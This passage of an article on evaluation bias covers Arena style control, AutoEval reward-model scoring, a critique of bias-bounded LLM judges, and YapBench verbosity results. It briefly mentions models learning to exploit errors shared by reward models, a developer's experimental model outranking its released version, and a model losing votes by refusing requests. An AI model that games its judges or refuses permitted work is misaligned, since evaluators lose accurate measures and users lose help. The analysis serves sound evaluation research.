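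In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If each feature has a standard deviation of one, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins about 56% of the time. The same difference in lists gives it a win rate of only about 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

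| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With style control, the leader stayed first, while two small models fell well below larger ones. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes GPT-4o mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks. It also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost some votes by refusing requests, a loss that style control doesn't correct.

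LMSYS warns that these are correlations. A step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, and the length coefficient would then include some of the effect of quality. The regression also applies the same length coefficient to useful detail and filler, and to every model. AlpacaEval instead fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone as controls. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, while emojis had almost no effect. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

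According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the experimental version of Llama ranked second, but the version Meta released ranked 32nd. A developer can therefore win votes with a model that differs from the one it releases, although style may not explain the whole difference in rank.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that its search leaderboard switched to a ranking without style control in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in chat. The text leaderboard still had a style-controlled ranking in 2026, when the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public data lacked a model shown on the site.

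In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that started with a single model and later became comparisons. Voters favored models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns, and Arena now corrects for this. The effect resembles family preference, although the voters are people rather than language models. They may have chosen the first model because they liked its developer's style, or models from the same developer may have continued the conversation more smoothly.

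The rankings now also use model judges. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates the launch of AutoEval to July 30, 2026. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of human votes to give each new model a provisional score, which Arena updates once enough people have voted. In a test on models released after the reward model's training data ended, the provisional and human rankings correlated above 0.98. The reward model also predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

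AutoEval could provide a public test for judge drift. If developers' models learned to exploit errors that reward models share, provisional scores would increasingly exceed the human scores that replaced them. Arena would have to keep one version of its reward model fixed so that updates to the reward model didn't affect the comparison.

### Bounding the effect of a bias

Arena-Hard-Auto has model judges score answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses it to test a method that limits how much a bias can move the scores, even if the cause of the bias is unknown.

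They first alter answers in ways that shouldn't affect their quality, such as reformatting them, and calculate $\Delta$, the root-mean-square change in the judge's scores. They then pull every score towards a common center, multiplying its distance from that center by a factor $\alpha$, and add random noise. The resulting guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big]\le\delta.$$

$D$ is the original set of answers, $D'$ is the same set with one answer altered, and $M$ gives the list of adjusted scores. With $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, altering one answer has at most a 1% chance of moving the list by a distance of more than 0.5.

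The guarantee applies to one judge and one set of answers. The experiments measured formatting bias and "schematic" bias, which is the part of a judge's overall score that its scores on individual criteria don't explain. They didn't measure length bias or self-preference. The guarantee covers these and other unmeasured biases only if their effects are no larger than those of the measured biases.

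Feuer and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open-weight judges. The adjusted results correlated with the original rankings at 61% to 99%, with most above 80%. They take this as evidence that the method keeps real differences between models while removing the effects of bias.

The correlations don't support that conclusion, because shrinking every score by the same factor can't change their order. The guarantee requires

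$$\alpha\,\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}<\tau.$$

For one of the open-weight judges, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the paper's figures imply a schematic sensitivity of about 0.95, so the factor $\alpha$ must be below 0.04. Scores of 8 and 6, shrunk toward a center of 7, become roughly 7.04 and 6.96. This reduces the effect of reformatting, but it also reduces every real difference in quality. A model that ranked first because of its formatting would still rank first.

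The noise doesn't solve this problem because the theorem sets a maximum amount of noise but no minimum. A developer could add almost none and keep the guarantee, the original ranking and its biases. The definition of $D'$ is also too narrow to cover a change in style, since it changes only one answer, and a model trained to use headings would probably use them in most of its 500 answers.

### Whether newer models write more

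Rankings show what judges and voters reward, but measuring the effect on released models requires examining their answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced YapBench in January 2026, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough: 60 empty or unclear messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply they considered sufficient, such as "George Orwell" for the author of *1984*.

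A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds a reference reply, or zero if the answer is no longer than that reply. The count excludes markdown symbols and hidden reasoning. The overall index is the average of the median scores for the three kinds of prompt. When the prompt was only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson, among other things.

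GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, wrote the least of all 76 entries, with an index of 23. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote the most, with 1,427. Within product lines, newer models did not consistently write more:

| Product line | Excess characters, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 23, GPT-4 51, GPT-4 Turbo 253, GPT-4o 167, GPT-5 101, GPT-5.2 87 |
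| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 200, 4.5: 285 |
| Claude Haiku | 3.5: 401, 4.5: 333 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 540, 3: 226 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5: 211, 3: 339 |
| GLM | 4.5: 1,427, 4.6: 931, 4.7: 66 |

Among the 57 entries with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21. The paper calls this a mild upward trend, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in excess length. If the entries are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.05 to 0.45, which includes zero.

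The OpenAI and GLM results show that length can fall between releases, so any pressure towards longer answers can be reversed. The results don't show why length fell, but the developers may have penalized it, changed their judges or trained the models to follow users' intentions more closely.

Length also depends on the request. GPT-5 added a median of 8.5 characters to factual answers but 273 to replies to unclear messages. GPT-4o added 49 characters to factual answers and 396 to one-line coding answers. A model could therefore become briefer on YapBench while its essays or medical advice grew longer.

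The published results also stop with models from 2025. To look for drift in later releases, researchers could give every model in a product line the same open-ended prompts and track phrasing as well as length. Neither YapBench nor Arena's style features would detect a habit such as opening every reply with the same word.
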